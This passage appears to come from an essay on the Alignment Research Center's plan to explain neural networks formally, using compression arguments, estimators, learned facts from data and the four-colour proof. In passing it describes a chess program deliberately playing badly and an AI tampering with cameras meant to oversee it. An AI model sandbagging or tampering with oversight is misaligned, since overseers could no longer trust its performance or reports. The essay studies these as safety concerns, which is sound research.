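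But trained weights aren't random draws. The four-number transformer's weights take up about 33 kilobytes. Because the network learned from randomly generated sequences, a training program of a few kilobytes and a random seed should be enough to reproduce the weights. Like AlphaZero, this network probably has a description much shorter than itself, though it is slow to use. For a language model, such a description must also include the training text, which usually takes up far more space than the weights.

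The counting argument can't show that any particular network is incompressible. Finding a shorter description would prove that a network is compressible, but proving that none exists is usually impossible. Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed, consistent set of axioms can prove lower bounds on description length only up to some fixed number of bits, however long the string being described is. So the claim that a large trained network has no shorter description is at best a reasonable guess.

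The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan allows an explanation to be as long as the network's weights or several times longer, so it doesn't need a shorter description of the network. ARC defends this limit by arguing that an object's non-redundant structure shouldn't be much larger than the object. A counting argument suggests why this might be true. Suppose someone lists m unrelated claims before looking at a network whose weights take up n bits, and each claim has an even chance of being true. On average, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ of the 2ⁿ possible settings of the weights satisfy the whole list. If m is n + 20, the chance that even one setting does is about one in a million. If a network did satisfy the list, some of the claims would almost certainly follow from others, and an explanation would only have to state the independent ones.

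This reasoning works only for facts chosen in advance, because anyone who picks facts after seeing the network can find plenty of coincidences. It also limits only how much an explanation has to state, not how much work it takes to derive the network's behavior from those statements.

### Is running the network the cheapest way to learn about it?

Running the network is usually the best way to find its output for one particular input. ARC is interested in averages and probabilities over many inputs, and the length of a network's description poorly predicts the length of a proof about them.

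The additive scoring model with random weights has almost no shorter description, yet a certificate of 20 numbers proves its minimum over 10⁴⁰ inputs. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, has code that fits on a few pages, but its output looks random. Suppose a hash function takes 512 bits as input, and the claim is that the first bit of its output is 1 for between 49 and 51 per cent of inputs. A random function would typically be within 2⁻²⁵⁷ of an even split, so hardly anyone would doubt the claim. But proving it by brute force would take about 10¹⁵⁴ runs, and nobody knows a remotely feasible proof for the hash functions in common use. The Alignment Research Center gives this as an example of a lack of structure that is too hard to prove.

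Mike Winer of ARC gives an example from number theory. Let λ(i) be 1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The problem is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. If the two signs are equally common and the signs of different numbers are unrelated, the best guess is zero. Mathematicians have proved that the two signs are equally common in the long run, but not that the signs of different numbers are unrelated. Winer says this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved.

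Whether any method takes less computation than running the network depends on the question and on whether we want a proof or an estimate. A heuristic argument immediately gives an estimate of one half for the probability that the first bit of a hash function's output is 1, but finding an input with a particular hash is still infeasible.

The claim that nothing takes less computation than running the network is false in general, because the cubic proof for the four-number transformer takes far less than running the model on every sequence. But for the 432-parameter network, no published deduction from the weights is as accurate as even a modest number of random runs, so the claim may still be true of many trained networks.

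### Can a person understand it?

ARC's executive director, replying to readers of *Returning to ARC*, says that ARC wants an "exhaustive fine-grained understanding" and never expects to leave out the fine detail. ARC would handle larger models by using more compute, so the explanations would get longer as the models grew.

One reader asked what this would mean for a chess program. The director answered that predicting how often it beats another program would require an explanation of both players. The explanation wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess, although someone might be able to extract them by posing a precise question whose answer was the rules. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, the estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, without any indication that the bad play was deliberate.

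ARC's approach gives up the chance that someone reading an explanation might notice a danger they hadn't thought to ask about, because people have to state a danger as a precise question before they can use an estimator to assess it. But ARC's explanation doesn't have to leave out the edge cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect to be lost in an explanation short enough for a human to understand.

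### Where the patternless part goes

Allowing a long explanation doesn't get rid of the parts of a network that follow no pattern. In a formal proof, they become structureless error. The proof has to either calculate their effect, which takes computation, or use a worst-case estimate, which loosens the bound.

In a heuristic estimate, the patternless part adds to the running time. In ARC's example of a circuit that depends on only ten of its 100 input bits, the explanation doesn't include the average output of 49 per cent, which ARC considers part of the circuit's unexplainable randomness. The average of 1,024 coin flips typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point difference doesn't need a reason. To find the exact figure, the estimator has to run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of the ten bits.

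We can work out how this compares with sampling. Suppose the output depends on M effectively random values, each 0 or 1, and there is time to compute N of them. The estimator adds up the values it has computed and guesses ½ for each of the others. Its expected squared error is (M − N)/4M², while N random samples have an expected squared error of about 1/4N. If f = N/M is the fraction of the values that the estimator computes, then

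$$\frac{\text{squared error of the estimator}}{\text{squared error of sampling}} = \frac{N(M-N)}{M^2} = f(1-f)$$

This is never more than ¼, so the estimator always beats sampling. Its advantage is smallest when it has time for half of the values. With time for only a few, it does much better than sampling because ½ was already a good guess, and with time for nearly all of them, its answer is nearly exact.

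So a network's randomness barely reduces the accuracy of a first estimate of its average output, but improving that estimate takes many runs. Halving the typical error of 1.6 percentage points takes 768 of the 1,024 runs. If 40 input bits mattered instead of ten, the first estimate would typically be within 0.00005 percentage points of the true average, but halving that error would take more than 800 billion runs. All this assumes that training didn't select the circuit for an unusual average.

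The estimate for prime factors works the same way. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number, their λ values add up to 40. Random sampling divides by 1,000 and gives an average of 0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator divides by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000004, because nothing shows that the unchecked numbers are similar. If the signs behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better.

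ARC's executive director makes a similar distinction for neural networks. ARC wants π to capture everything a network has learned, but expects the network's behavior to also contain an exponential amount of unstructured detail. ARC's algorithms would capture more of this detail the longer they run. This answers the objection about length because the explanation doesn't have to contain the irreducible part, but capturing that part takes running time instead. This limits how precise an estimate can be when computed in a practical amount of time.

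### Facts that the network learned from data

Networks trained on real data also contain facts whose explanation lies outside the network. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, which nobody could work out from the weights. A former ARC researcher calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks ARC's plan is most likely to fail because of them.

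The critic argues that some of these facts have to be taken as given, without a reason, and that it isn't clear where to stop. If we can take it as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", perhaps we can also take it as given that the model behaves well whenever it is tested. The explanation would then leave out the reason for the good behavior, which is what matters for safety.

The problem doesn't arise for small networks trained on tasks like finding the second-largest number, because both the network and the right answer have mathematical definitions, so in principle everything about them can be explained. The critic worries that ARC is avoiding the hardest question by working on these networks. ARC suggests putting a generative model in front of the network to make the input distribution precise. But the generator also learned from real data, so its weights now contain the unexplained facts.

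Some of the facts that explain a model's behavior aren't in any model's weights. A model that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, and one that searches the web depends on what people have written there. Everyday explanations also rely on other people's goals. We expect to find food in a supermarket because its staff are fairly competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even if we don't know where they buy it. An explanation of an AI that hires people or builds other AIs would also need to rely on others' goals and competence. But it would be dangerous to explain an AI guarding a diamond by its competence and its goal of making the cameras show the diamond, because this explanation fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

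One ARC researcher first replied that a formal theory of explanations would be useful even without a way to handle empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception they could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe over a formally defined distribution, which they didn't find very compelling. The researcher still thought that empirical regularities were no harder than the rest of the plan, and that they would be easier to study once ARC knew what a formal explanation looked like.

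In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer. ARC had previously been willing to accept some logical facts without a reason, such as a chess program's valuation of a queen at nine pawns. This worried the researcher, because an explanation might also include "the model tells the truth" without a reason. ARC now intends to explain everything that results from computation alone, including how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, so that only facts about data from an unknown source could go unexplained.

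The researcher thinks ARC only needs to prefer simple facts about the data, not draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough to store in a tiny part of the model's weights. But the statement that this particular model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself. To treat it as a fact about the data, we would have to suppose that something had drawn inputs at random and thrown away every one on which this model misbehaves. No reasonable learning method would adopt that hypothesis when simpler ones fit the data.

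ARC would handle outside tools in the same way, by learning simple facts about them, for example that a calculator gives accurate results. The researcher agreed with the critic that aligning an AI doesn't guarantee that the AIs it builds will be aligned. ARC would offer AI researchers the same techniques it offers human ones. The critic was no longer following ARC's work closely enough to respond in detail.

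The new answer is better than the old one because it gives a reason to treat the two facts about "Obama" and good behavior differently. But nobody has tested it on a trained model. It also depends on separating facts about the data from facts about the model, which might be hard when developers train a model on text that its earlier versions wrote. The researcher thinks ARC could test the idea fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't do yet. The researcher also acknowledges that the new approach moves the difficulty to earlier steps of the plan.

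One of those earlier steps is finding the explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

### Does an unreadable certificate explain anything?

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof supposes that some maps need a fifth colour and considers the smallest of them. Appel and Haken listed 1,482 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. They then used a computer to confirm that a map containing any of these arrangements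 can be coloured with four colours if a smaller map can. Since every map smaller than the smallest counterexample needs at most four colours, the counterexample can't exist.

Appel and Haken wrote that mathematicians who hadn't followed the work leading up to their proof of the four colour theorem were "rather dismayed" by its length and its use of computers. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, says the proof forced mathematicians to question what proof and mathematical truth are.

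The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it themselves. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the work. He therefore saw that part as a gap in the proof, filled by the result of a well-designed experiment. In his view, anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means.

Paul Teller replied that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but isn't part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and that trusting a long hand calculation also involves evidence from experience, such as the reliability of the person doing it. Secco and Pereira (2017) revisit the distinction between proofs and experiments, which they trace to Wittgenstein, and conclude that some of the supposed problems disappear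 when looked at differently. Mathematicians have also written out the whole proof in Coq, a proof assistant, so nobody has to trust a program written specially for this theorem.

These replies convincingly show that we can rely on such a proof, but not that it gives a reason. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to solve the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They proved that this is possible for n = 7,824 but impossible for n = 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and the proof that none of them works takes up almost 200 terabytes, although a computer can reconstruct it from a 68-gigabyte certificate. A program has checked the proof, but the proof gives a human reader no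 idea why the limit is 7,824.

We could therefore say that a certificate like this provides only a warrant, which entitles us to believe a claim without showing why it is true. Mathematicians seem to want more than a warrant. In 1852 Augustus De Morgan wrote that a student had asked him for "a reason for a fact which I did not know was a fact". Appel and Haken proved that fact, now called the four-color theorem, but more than 20 years later Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still described it as "not yet fully understood". According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Carsten Thomassen helped produce a new computer proof and still hopes for one that doesn't need a computer. A neural network verifier's certificate, with its thousands of separate cases, also seems to be only a warrant.

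However, the new proof of the four-colour theorem shows that a longer proof can contain more insight. It uses 8,202 arrangements, about 13 times the 633 in a 1997 proof. The 1997 proof gave a method for colouring a map with n regions, but the number of steps was proportional to n² because a computer had to find and simplify the arrangements one at a time. For the new proof, Thomassen and his colleagues studied parts of a map that earlier proofs had mostly ignored, where every region has exactly six neighbours. They found arrangements that a computer can simplify at the same time without the changes interfering with one another, which reduces the number of steps to about n log n. Quanta Magazine reports that they are now applying the same techniques to maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

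ARC's explanations would have to be useful in a similar way. The triples proof settles one question, but the matching sampling principle requires a single π to help with many questions chosen only after the algorithm has built it. Surprise accounting also penalizes a list of separate cases if the cases share a cause. For these reasons, it is reasonable to call π an explanation, even if only an algorithm can use it.

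The comparison has a weakness. People understand the main idea of the new four-colour proof and leave only the individual cases to a computer, but π may have no main idea that a person could grasp. ARC's explanations also don't provide a warrant, because nobody can confirm that they leave nothing out. For someone deciding whether to deploy the network, that is a more serious problem than being unable to read the explanation.
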